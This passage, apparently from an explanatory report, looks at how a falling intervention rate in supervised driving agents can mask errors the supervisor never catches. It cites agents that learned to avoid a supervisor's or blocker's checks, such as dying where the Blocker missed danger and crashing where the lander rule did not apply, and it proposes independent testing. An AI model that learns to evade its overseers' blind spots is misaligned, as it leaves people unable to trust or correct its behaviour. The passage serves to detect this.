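| Interventions | 38 | 1.9 |
| Share of errors caught (percent) | 76 | 16 |

The intervention rate falls by 95 percent, but the car follows too closely just as often as before. It still makes 12 errors per 100 drives, most of a kind that nobody has ever corrected, yet the supervisor may seem unnecessary because interventions now occur only about once in 50 drives.

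The hidden error could even become more common. If following closely gets the car to its destination sooner, the task reward encourages it, and a penalty for takeovers doesn't discourage it. In Road Runner, the agent learned to die in a place where the Blocker didn't recognize the danger. Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that checked only the lander's horizontal movement. The agents learned to avoid its stops, and when the RIFT agents failed, they crashed into the ground, which the supervisor's rule didn't cover. The intervention rate can also fall because the supervisor becomes tired or more trusting, even if the agent hasn't changed.

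Finding the hidden error requires measuring errors without relying on the supervisor's decisions. The car could drive unsupervised in a simulator or on a closed track while an instrument records every time the gap to the next car falls below a fixed limit. If the error occurs in one drive in ten, it has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent drives. Pronovost and colleagues tested their agents this way, scoring them on the original task with no supervisor present and measuring the intervention rate separately.

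If letting the agent drive alone would be too dangerous, a second person could review a random sample of recordings from periods without a takeover, without knowing what the supervisor decided. Testers could also show the supervisor recordings of known errors, mixed with ordinary driving, and count how many of each kind the supervisor catches, which gives an estimate of $c_k$. In this example, the estimate would be zero for following too closely.

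The instrument and the recordings can reveal only errors that somebody thought to test for. Counting collisions on unsupervised test drives also captures crashes with causes that nobody expected, but it requires many more drives if crashes are rare.
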